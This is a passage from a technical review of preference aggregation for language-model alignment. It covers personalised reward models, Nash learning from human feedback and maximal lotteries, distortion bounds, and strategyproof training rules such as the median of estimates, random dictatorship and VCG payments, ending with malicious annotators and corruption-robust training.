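A calibrated ensemble can also leave out small minorities. If 2% of people oppose everyone else on every pair, ignoring them adds only 0.0004 to the squared error, compared with 0.01 for a 10% minority. An ensemble of four or six models will probably use its capacity to fit larger disagreements. The advantage is that a fake group has little power, because 2% of annotators can change the target share on any pair by at most two percentage points. MaxMin-RLHF has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it can give a tiny group complete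 control.

Halpern and colleagues also worry about extreme reward models, and prove that a developer can remove those that disagree most with the population without losing too much calibration. But the guarantee is weak at realistic values. For example, an ensemble might have an error of 0.01 on data where even the best reward model disagrees with annotators 16% of the time. If "extreme" means roughly three times the lowest possible disagreement, the theorem covers only models that disagree more than 88% of the time. It also allows the error to rise to 0.36, which is worse than predicting 50% for every pair. Removing outlying models also has the same risk as removing unusual annotators.

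### A reward for every user

Full personalisation gives each user a separate reward model. This has a clear benefit when people want different things for themselves. Suppose two equally common types of user each get one unit of value from their own favourite response and none from the other type's. Any single policy yields an average of half a unit per user, while giving each type its favourite yields a full unit for everyone.

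Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, offer a partial solution. Their method uses what a chatbot already knows about a user's groups, which may overlap, to decide how often to give her each response. It learns from one comparison per person. Training a separate policy for every combination of 20 groups could require over a million policies, but the number of labels this method needs grows only slowly with the number of groups. The size of the smallest group matters much more, because halving its share doubles the number of labels needed.

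One test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 8% more value than the method did. This gap was 28% for a method that served everyone the same mix and 12% for choosing a coffee at random. A second test used answers to a science question, rated by a language model playing different people. There the gap was 7% for the method, 36% for serving everyone the same mix and 74% for random choice. Tailoring helped in both tests, though random choice was nearly as good for coffee, where none of the options was plainly wrong.

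Competition might encourage companies to personalise well. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a market where AI providers have their own aims and users choose the provider that serves them best. If, for each user, a suitable combination of the providers' interests approximates the user's own, competition between personalised models benefits every user nearly as much as a perfectly aligned provider would with the information common to all providers. When each provider has to offer everyone the same model, the market can settle on models that give users no useful information. But the theory assumes that users can work out which model serves them best, which is hard when they are asking because they don't know the answer.

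Personalisation needs much more data from each person. Most annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment gave far too few comparisons to fit thousands of separate weights. Shared traits would reduce the number of weights, but a new user still starts with no labels. The training algorithm may also need to change. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies a structural problem with a popular algorithm that normalises rewards within groups. The problem arises when those rewards reflect different preferences, and the paper proposes a modified version of the algorithm.

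The main objection is still that personalisation may narrow what people see. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly for this reason. With only a handful of policies, many users share each one, and the chatbot can show answers from several at once. But a user who always picks the same policy still ends up with a narrow view, so a developer may have to limit the choice on contested facts. Shirali and colleagues likewise think a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

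### Decisions whose effects fall on others

In the market Collina and colleagues describe, what a user gets depends on her own actions and the state of the world, but not on what other users do. This assumption fits a request for a recipe or a simpler explanation, but not a landlord's request that a chatbot write an eviction letter. The landlord can reasonably decide the letter's length and formality, but her preferences shouldn't determine whether it may misstate the tenant's rights, because the tenant would be harmed. Instructions for making a weapon are a more extreme case, since the user may be the only person who benefits.

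Some decisions produce one result for many people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses kidney allocation and charitable food distribution as examples. A hospital needs one allocation policy for all its patients, but two patients may each prefer a rule that gives them the only available kidney. More personal data will not make their preferences compatible. A system that moderates a public forum, or writes the one summary of a dispute that everybody will read, must also produce one result for people who want different ones. Separate reward models can still show a developer who would gain or lose from each policy.

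## Choosing by lottery: Nash learning from human feedback

A policy can serve everybody without giving everybody the same answer. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a developer can train one to give response A half the time and other responses the rest. Voting theorists have studied lotteries of this kind for decades, because in some disagreements, whichever option wins, a majority would prefer another.

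### A majority cycle and its lottery

Three groups of people rank three responses as follows.

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Each person's ranking is consistent, yet 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This cycle arises because a different pair of groups makes up each majority. The first and third groups put A above B, the first and second put B above C, and the second and third put C above A. Whichever response the developer picks, at least 60% of people would prefer a specific alternative.

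A Bradley–Terry reward model resolves the cycle by scoring B highest, since B has the highest average win rate (55%, against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C). If the starting model produces all three equally often, the trained policy produces B about two-thirds of the time with β = 10 and almost always with β = 100, even though 65% of people prefer A to B.

A maximal lottery avoids picking one winner. Let the margin $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. Here the margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. A lottery $p$ is maximal if no response beats it on average:

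$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,M(y,z)\ge 0\quad\text{for every response } z$$

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. This gives A 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3, and the lottery's average margins are:

- against A: 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0
- against B: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0
- against C: 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0

Every response ties with the lottery, so every mixture of them ties with it too.

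The probabilities don't match the size of the groups. B is the first choice of 35% of people, but the lottery picks it only 20% of the time, and half of the time it gives those people the response they like least. Someone who expects a lottery to pick responses in proportion to their support will find this odd.

A deterministic rule can also break the cycle without being arbitrary. Ranked Pairs, for example, drops the narrowest majority, C's over A, and picks A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method based on a game in which one player moves first and the other replies. If the first player has to choose one of these three responses, it should also choose A, whose worst defeat is the narrowest. But both approaches would then choose A every time, even though 60% of people prefer C to A.

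### The game and how self-play approximates it

A developer can't list every possible response and calculate the lottery by hand. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a way to train a language model towards it. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$, the method looks for

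$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Nash learning from human feedback sets up a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing on its own. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, this solution is the maximal lottery.

In self-play, the model generates two responses to a prompt, and the preference model's output when comparing them serves as the reward. If each new policy learned only to beat the last one, training would go in circles. A policy that always gave A would lose to one that gave C, which would lose to one that gave B, which would lose to A again. Averaging over all past policies solves this in theory, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead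 trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the starting model.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model also helps. With weight $\tau$, the objective becomes

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

A larger $\tau$ means a stronger penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to responses like those the preference model was trained on, where its predictions are more reliable, and guarantees a single equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to describe players who favour better moves without always making the best one. If the starting model in the example produces A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium policy produces them 44%, 32% and 24% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.1, and 51%, 21% and 28%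 of the time when $\tau$ is 0.01.

A weak penalty therefore brings the policy closer to the true lottery, but it slows training. Munos and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the policy's divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. By this bound, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps with $\tau$ = 0.1 and 800,000 with $\tau$ = 0.01. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

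### Tests of the method

Munos and colleagues tested several versions of the method on summarising text, with PaLM 2, a large Google model, as the judge. The judge preferred the best version of Nash-MD to an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. Plain self-play was about even with RLHF, at 49%, and a model trained only to beat the starting model won 15% of the time. The result depended heavily on the blend, since versions that gave more weight to the starting model also lost to RLHF. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better, partly because the two relied on different learned models. The language models involved are also long out of date.

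*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) used simulated preferences, including the pattern from the earlier example with five annotators. RLHF put nearly all its probability on B, the Borda winner. The method based on maximal lotteries put nearly all of its on A, which a majority prefers to each of the others. Both results match the theory, so the test confirms that each trained model favours the answer its rule selects, but it can't show which answer people would be happier with.

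Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model should depend less than a reward model on which responses are in the data. A reward model summarises how a response does against all the others in one number, whereas a preference model can learn each pairwise comparison separately. This removes the dependence on the mix of alternatives that affects the Borda count, but only with enough data. If annotators never compare A with C, the preference model also has to extrapolate that result.

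### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the chance of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, if there are at least three annotators and their rankings are random. This holds even if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits. The chance of a Condorcet winner also shrinks. With three annotators, it falls to roughly a tenth when the number of responses grows a hundredfold.

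Real people don't draw their rankings at random, and the available data suggest that cycles are much less common in small sets of responses. For *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues recruited two panels of five professional designers to rank images from four recent generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2. Each designer's choices formed a consistent ranking. On all nine criteria, majority cycles were no more common than the 21% that random rankings would produce. *TasteRoute* (2026) found cycles in 7% of its sets of generated videos. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in votes on a selection of chatbots, although the results as a whole didn't fit a single ordering.

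These figures don't show how often a chatbot's users would form a cycle. Small panels produce some cycles by chance. Three people ranking three responses at random will form one about once in 18 tries, and asking more people might reveal a clear winner. On the other hand, four images are far fewer than the responses a language model could write to one prompt. Two of the three studies also concern pictures and videos, and the third compares whole models rather than answers to a particular question.

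### How much welfare a rule can lose

The lottery has a second justification, which doesn't depend on cycles. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much utilitarian welfare a rule can lose because it sees only comparisons. Each person $i$ places a value $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 on each response, and chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_i(y)-u_i(z)))$. The sharpness $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. If $W(y)$ is the average value of response $y$ and $W(f)$ is the average value that rule $f$ delivers with unlimited labels, the rule's distortion is

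$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{\text{populations}}\frac{\max_y W(y)}{W(f)}$$

A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average, while a rule with a distortion of 2 could achieve as little as half of it.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery's distortion is exactly

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. For the Borda winner, distortion grows at least in proportion to $\eta$ and at most in proportion to $\eta^2$.

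| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lottery's distortion | Upper limit for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof for the lottery is short. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and $\eta$ is $\ell=(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$. Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to bound a win rate by average values:

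$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\left(\tfrac14 W(y)-\ell\,W(z)\right)$$

The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with any response, including the one with the highest welfare. Substituting the lottery for $y$ and the highest-welfare response for $z$ therefore makes the left side of the inequality at least zero, so that response has at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the lottery's welfare. This ratio equals the formula above. The proof for the Borda winner uses the inequality twice, with the average response in the dataset as an intermediate step, so its upper limit is the square of the lottery's.

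No rule can guarantee more from one anonymous comparison per person. A version of the college chatbot example shows why. Let η be 5. Low-income students, a fifth of users, value the answer that mentions the grant at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining users value the grant answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The low-income students choose the grant answer 99% of the time, while the other users, whose preference is weak, reject it only 62% of the time. Overall, it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and all the other answers tie with one another. The labels therefore don't distinguish the grant answer from the others, although its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many other answers, any rule will probably choose one of them and get about 2.5 times less average value.

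RLHF looks much worse relative to NLHF once a penalty or limit keeps the policy near its starting model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where most labels involve a response that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those labels well but misorders the remaining responses, which are the only ones the policy can choose. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$, while NLHF keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model. This case needs a large mismatch between the dataset and the starting model, but developers often collect labels on responses from the model they are training. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be when the dataset and starting model match.

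### What the bounds assume

The bounds assume a single prompt, unlimited labels on every pair, and a policy that can give each response any probability. A real preference model must also predict many comparisons that nobody has made, since even 100 responses form 4,950 pairs. Brodkey and colleagues show that a developer can save labels by always comparing a response from the current policy with a random alternative. For 100 responses, the factor in their guarantee that depends on the number of responses then falls from 4,950 to 99.

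The guarantee also assumes that values lie on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same sharpness, although real annotators differ in how closely they pay attention. The guarantee gets worse as $\eta$ grows and choices become more consistent, because people who always choose the response they value more reveal nothing about how much more they value it. At $\eta$ = 10, the lottery might deliver only a fifth of the best possible average.

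The claim that no rule can do better also depends on how many comparisons each person makes. When each person makes two or more, Gölz and colleagues prove it only for rules that rarely choose a response that loses to all the others. A rule that uses how each person's comparisons relate to one another might find the grant answer.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the average over the whole population. In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment, NLHF served everyone the same mix, which left a gap of 28% for the worst-served group. Their tailored method extends the lottery's guarantee to every group the developer names in advance, with a bound close to 1 for groups whose members nearly all share a favourite.

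### Copies, close contests and minorities

Adding an exact copy of one option doesn't change the lottery's probabilities for the others. In the earlier election with 23 voters, where a second copy of B changed the Borda winner from C to B, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 27%, 64% and 9%. With the second copy added, the two copies of B share the same 64%.

Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still change the result, however close the copy is. If A beats B by 50.5% to 49.5%, the lottery always gives A. A new version of B with one typo corrected might win over one person in a hundred and beat A by the same narrow margin. If it also beats the original B, the lottery will always give the new version, whereas a fitted reward would hardly have changed.

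The same thing can happen without any new response. In the example with a cycle, some of the people who rank B first might change their minds about C and A. As their number approaches 10% of the population, the lottery approaches 62.5% for A and 37.5% for C. Once it passes 10%, A beats both others and gets 100%. Munos and colleagues see it as an advantage of NLHF that its answer changes smoothly with the population, but without the penalty this is true only while the cycle lasts. The penalty smooths the jump but gives the starting model more influence.

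When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always gives that response, even if 49% of people like it least or, as in the example with five annotators, another response might be a better compromise. Liu and colleagues see NLHF as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Their theorem that such a winner is unlikely to exist applies only to large sets of responses and random rankings. With two responses and no tie, the lottery always picks the one the majority prefers. A minority that wants a share of the answers would do better under a rule that picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response.

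### When chance is a fair answer

A lottery is hard to defend when one of the answers is dangerous or wrong. If annotators' preferences among three pieces of advice about chest pain form a cycle, a lottery may give two patients with the same symptoms different advice, and one of them may die as a result. In such cases, a cycle is a reason to ask a doctor instead. Users can also defeat a lottery by asking again until they get the answer they want.

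Choosing a response at random is more acceptable when all the candidates are good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each, and on 79% of the prompts at least two annotators accepted more than one response. *TasteRoute* describes a set of videos that all three annotators found acceptable, although each had a different favourite and their majority preferences formed a cycle. Nobody loses much if one of those videos is chosen at random, and over many requests each person will sometimes get their favourite. But comparisons don't record whether a response is acceptable, so a developer would have to ask annotators that separately and exclude unacceptable responses before drawing from the rest.

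When several answers are acceptable, a chatbot can often show two of them or ask the user which she wants. So a lottery is most useful when the system can give only one answer and people have equally strong claims to getting the one they prefer. For example, a summary of a political dispute has to present one side first. Neither order is wrong, but supporters of each side may want theirs to come first, and a coin toss gives them an equal chance.

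## Annotators who misreport: the median rule and its cost

A lottery, like all the other rules for combining annotators' judgements, still depends on what they report. An annotator may be able to bring the model closer to the one she wants by giving false answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask how much she can gain this way and what must be given up to prevent it.

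### How a lie pays off

In the simplest example, two annotators, here called Maya and Tom, value responses by a weighted sum of two features. Maya cares only about the first feature and Tom only about the second, so their true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response A has features (½, ½) and response B has (¾, 0). The developer estimates both sets of weights from the annotators' comparisons and chooses the response with the highest total value across both annotators.

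| Maya reports | Reported total for A | Reported total for B | Choice | Maya's true value | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honestly | 1 | ¾ | A | ½ | 1 |
| (1, −1), falsely | ½ | ¾ | B | ¾ | ¾ |

Maya doesn't mind the second feature, but by pretending to dislike it she makes A look worthless to her. She gains ¼ and Tom loses ½. When comparing two responses that were similar on the first feature, she would tell this lie by favouring the one with less of the second.

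The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for whoever is worst off and so gives people a reason to seem badly off. Suppose Tom's weights are (½, ½). If both report honestly, the method picks A, because A is worth ½ to each of them and B is worth only ⅜ to Tom. If Maya instead reports (1, −1), A appears to be worth nothing to her, and the method picks B.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case where a single annotator destroys nearly all the welfare, however many others there are. She claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, because the response with the most of that feature also contains a little of something she likes. The construction only works if everyone else's preferences are very weak. With 101 annotators, the other 100 each have preferences a hundredth as strong as the method allows, so her exaggerated claim equals all of theirs combined.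 But she could exaggerate simply by always choosing consistently, since a Bradley–Terry fit interprets consistent choices as strong preferences.

### The cost of ruling out lies

A training method is strategyproof here if no annotator can expect to get a better policy by labelling according to false preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ annotators reaches at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare (1% with 100 annotators), even with unlimited labels.

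The proof for methods that don't use chance gives each response its own feature, so annotators can hold any ranking and a method that picks one response is a voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always follows one annotator. Suppose that annotator values A at 1 and B at just under 1, while the other $k-1$ annotators value B at 1 and A at 0. The method picks A, for a total value of 1, although B would have given almost $k$. A method can avoid dictatorship by only ever choosing between two fixed responses, but then everyone may want a third and value those two at almost nothing.

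This worst case arises only when the population disagrees almost completely with the dictator. If most people want the same thing, following one of them does little harm. The theorem assumes that annotators may hold any preferences and that the developer cannot charge or reward them for their answers.

Methods that use chance need a separate argument. Drawing an annotator at random and giving her favourite response is strategyproof, and it does well in the example above because it nearly always draws someone who wants B. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on Allan Gibbard's 1978 theorem about lotteries. As they state it, every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two fixed options. They then describe $k$ annotators who each have a different favourite, worth 1, but share a second choice, C, worth just under 1, and value everything else at almost nothing.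 C has a total value of nearly $k$, but drawing an annotator at random never selects it, so the expected total is about 1.

This part of the proof seems to have a gap. Suppose a rule draws an annotator at random and tosses a coin between her top two responses. She can't do better than naming her real top two, so she has no reason to lie. In this example the rule picks C half the time, which gives about half of the best possible welfare, far more than $1/k$. The rule does fail in a different example, where C is everyone's third choice and each person values her top three at about 1, because it never picks C. The $1/k$ limit may therefore hold for lotteries as well, but this proof doesn't establish it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a full characterisation of strategyproof lotteries, for people who care about expected value, as a long-standing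 open problem.

### A median instead of a total

Kleine Buening and colleagues respond by tolerating a small incentive to lie and restricting the problem. Their method is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable. It has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
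2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that her labels leave plausible.
3. For every way of picking one plausible set of weights per annotator, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Score each available policy by its lowest average reward under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

As in the earlier example with three ratings, the median limits exaggeration. The fourth step, the pessimistic one, discourages policies whose value depends on features the labels provide little information about.

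But the median alone doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose a third annotator, Lena, joins, and the developer still chooses between A and B.

| Annotator | True weights | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Tom | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lena | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.35 | 0.375 |

With median weights of (0.5, 0.4), A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.375, so the developer chooses A. If Maya claims not to care about the second feature, its median weight falls to 0.2, A's score drops to 0.35, and the developer chooses B. Maya does like the second feature, but she is willing to understate that because she can only get more of the first by giving up the second.

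Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude such trade-offs by assuming that the available policies can combine any average amount of one feature with any average amount of every other, within fixed limits. The developer can then choose the level of each feature separately, providing as much as possible if its median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. With exact estimates and an odd number of annotators, this is a majority vote on each feature, and someone who wants more of a feature has no reason to vote for less.

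Language models rarely have this freedom, since more thorough answers, for example, are usually longer. Even the example with Maya and Tom breaks the condition, because a policy that can only mix A and B can't provide a lot of both features. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of policies and non-linear rewards to future work.

### How much a liar can still gain

Suppose each annotator supplies $n$ labels and responses have $d$ features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ can gain at most

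$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting, where $c$ is a constant. The gain isn't zero because the estimates contain errors. An error can put a median on the wrong side of zero, and an annotator may be able to shift her labels to prevent or exploit this. Four times as many labels per person halve the limit.

The coverage term $\kappa_i$ is small if the annotator's comparisons are informative about every policy that training could produce. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually need good data only about the best policy, but wider coverage is needed here because a lie could push training towards any policy. The annotator can't weaken this protection through her answers, since $\kappa_i$ depends only on which pairs she sees. A developer could weaken it by choosing those pairs badly.

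The bound is loose at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features, $\sqrt{d/n}$ falls below 1 only once each person has given more than 4,096 labels, far more than annotators typically gave in Community Alignment. The constant can also be large. If rewards can reach 5, the proof's bound on the error in each annotator's weights contains a factor of about 150.

The second guarantee concerns how much welfare the method gives up when annotators are honest. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the loss is at most of order

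$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ accounts for the difference between the median and the average, and $k\sqrt{d/n}$ accounts for errors in the estimated weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the best policy as both the number of annotators and the number of labels from each grow.

That conclusion also requires the median and the average to coincide in the population, as they do when opinions are spread symmetrically. In the college chatbot example, the weight on grant information is 1 for low-income students, who are a fifth of users, and −0.1 for everyone else. Mentioning the grant raises total welfare, but the median weight is −0.1, so the method leaves it out, even with a million annotators. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, but for the same reason it fails the students with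 the most at stake.

### Fewer people, more labels from each

The two parts of the welfare bound pull in opposite directions if the developer can afford only a fixed total of $N = kn$ labels. More annotators reduce the gap between median and average, but leave fewer labels with which to estimate each person's weights. Setting the parts equal gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}=k\sqrt{\frac{dk}{N}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad k=N^{1/4}$$

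For a million labels, that is about 32 people. The table gives each term as a multiple of $\sqrt{d}$.

| Annotators | Labels from each | Gain from lying | Median instead of average | Estimation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 31,250 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.03 | 32 |

Minimising the sum of the two loss terms, rather than balancing them, gives an even smaller panel of 18. Doubling the size of the panel that balances the two terms requires 16 times as many labels.

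A panel of 32 would be a poor sample of the public. On a question that splits people evenly, its typical error would be almost nine percentage points, and a group that makes up 2% of the population would be missing from it about half the time. Each member would also have to make 31,250 comparisons, which would take 13 weeks of full-time work at one a minute.

These figures are calculated from an upper bound that ignores constants and coverage, so they don't prove that a larger panel must do worse. The factor $k$ in the second term may be an artifact of the proof, which adds up all the annotators' errors because a different annotator can be the median on each feature. But errors in a set of numbers can't move their median by more than the largest single error. A sharper analysis might therefore show that a developer can use many more annotators than this bound suggests.

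### Drawing an annotator at random

Random dictatorship avoids most of this estimation problem, at least in theory. For each request, the system picks an annotator at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and answers as she would want. Her report matters only when she is picked, and then an honest report gets her the answer she prefers. More generally, *Algorithmic Impact* shows that a strategyproof rule is equivalent to offering each person a menu that depends only on the others' reports and giving her the option she likes best.

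The same paper shows how a single model can carry out this lottery. It considers requests where a model chooses between two responses, and defines the model's impact as

$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z-\tfrac12)\big]$$

Here $\alpha_z$ is the difference in features between the two responses to request $z$, and $p_z$ is the probability that the model picks the first. The impact $\psi$ is the average amount of each feature that the model delivers, compared with choosing by coin toss. Someone with weights $\theta$ has welfare $\theta\cdot\psi$, so two systems with the same impact are equally good for everyone. A developer can therefore replace a lottery over many people's ideal models with a single randomized model that has the same impact, or one as close to it as the developer likes.

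Ordinary pooled RLHF can have this property by accident. If annotators choose without noise, and the comparisons in training match those the model will face in use, pooled training has the same impact as copying a randomly drawn annotator on each request. No annotator can then gain by misreporting. Maya's lie worked because the developer chose the response with the highest total, so an exaggerated dislike could change the choice. If the model instead picks each response as often as annotators do, she gains no extra influence by exaggerating.

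Real training violates both conditions. An annotator who slightly prefers A and would honestly choose it 60% of the time can increase her influence by choosing it every time. Strong optimisation of the policy also restores the incentive to misreport to change the result of a close contest.

Random dictatorship can also fall far short of the best possible welfare. In the college example, it would mention the grant one time in five, for an average value of 0.24 units out of a possible 1.2. This is still better than the median rule, which never mentions the grant. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people have a very strong preference and most have a weak preference in the opposite direction.

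The lottery did better in the paper's tests on four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the Community Alignment comparisons (2,387 annotators). It lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare, because the datasets lacked this extreme pattern. Some Community Alignment annotators still did worse than they would have with a coin toss, but this also happened under pooled RLHF and under the rule that maximises average welfare. The researchers took each person's weights from their recorded choices, and nobody was trying to cheat, so the tests measure the welfare lost by protecting against misreporting but not how well that protection works on real people.

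### Charging people for their influence

Another way to encourage honesty, from economics, is to charge people for the harm their reports do to others. The best-known version, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each person the difference between how well everyone else would do without her report and how well they do with it.

Suppose Maya's and Tom's values are in dollars. If Maya is honest, the developer chooses A, just as it would for Tom alone, so she pays nothing. If she lies and the developer switches to B, Tom's value falls from $0.50 to zero, so she pays $0.50 to gain $0.25.

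*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) combines such payments with pairwise comparisons, in an electricity market rather than in model training. Households compare options for shifting their heating or other power use, and a planner estimates their costs, decides who should adjust, and pays them. After $K$ well-chosen comparisons per household, a household can gain at most on the order of $d/\sqrt{K}$ by lying.

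In simulations with 1,000 comparisons each, Landolt and colleagues had one household overstate its cost parameters, whose true values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Overstating by 0.2 gained the household at most 0.22 when the planner paid each household its stated cost, and at most 0.01 with VCG payments. Overstating by 0.1 gained it at most 0.19 when stated costs were paid and 0.03 with VCG payments.

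It would be harder to use such payments in training. The method needs to know how much money each outcome is worth to each person. Landolt and colleagues infer this from comparisons by assuming they know how reliably each household picks the cheaper option. A developer usually wouldn't know this about its annotators. Many people would also object to a system where influence over a chatbot's politics depends on willingness to pay. Landolt and colleagues note that VCG payments need not balance, so the planner may have to cover a deficit. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

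VCG payments also fail when annotators collude. Suppose two annotators have Maya's original preferences, two have Tom's, and the first two both report (1, −3). The developer chooses B. Either false report alone would have led to B, so removing one changes nothing and neither liar pays. Each liar gains $0.25, while the other two annotators lose $0.50 each. Groups can also manipulate the median rule, because two people can trade votes, each supporting the feature the other cares about most.

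*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points to peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's and so needs no correct answer to check against. The simplest form pays annotators for agreeing, which would be risky on questions of value because members of a minority would earn more by giving the majority's answer. A more elaborate version, the Bayesian truth serum, pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so a minority answer can also earn the higher payment. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that most work on incentives assumes a pool of contracted professionals. It proposes estimating the quality of ordinary users' labels and then filtering or weighting them.

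### Strategic and malicious annotators

All these incentive schemes assume that an annotator wants a model that is better for her. A malicious annotator wants to damage the model, and may not care if she ends up worse off. Strategyproofness does not protect against someone who honestly reports that she prefers harmful responses. The last column of the table below assumes that such people make up 2% of annotators and have the same weight as everyone else.

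| Rule | What one self-interested liar can gain | What a malicious 2% can do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | Her preferred result, in some cases | Outweigh others who care much less |
| Median on each feature | At most of order √(d/n), if policies fill a box | Decide features on which the rest are almost evenly split |
| Random dictatorship | Nothing, if her weights are known exactly | Decide 2% of responses |
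| VCG payments | At most of order d/√K | Get results it is willing to pay for |

Random dictatorship gives the strongest protection against ordinary lying but does badly against malicious annotators. A user who makes 100 requests would have an 87% chance of getting at least one response that a malicious annotator chose. The median rule does much better on requests where nearly all honest annotators agree, such as whether to help someone build a weapon.

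Corruption-robust training aims to find a good policy as long as an attacker controls only a limited share of the data. It does not try to limit what a person can gain by lying. The methods differ in what they assume the attacker can change. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe work by Mandal and colleagues in which an attacker can alter both the labels and the recorded features of the responses in a fixed fraction of the samples. Work by Bukharin and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues covers only reversed preferences. A developer worried about annotators who deliberately click the wrong answer could use either kind of method, but one worried about tampering with the responses themselves needs the kind that also covers altered features.

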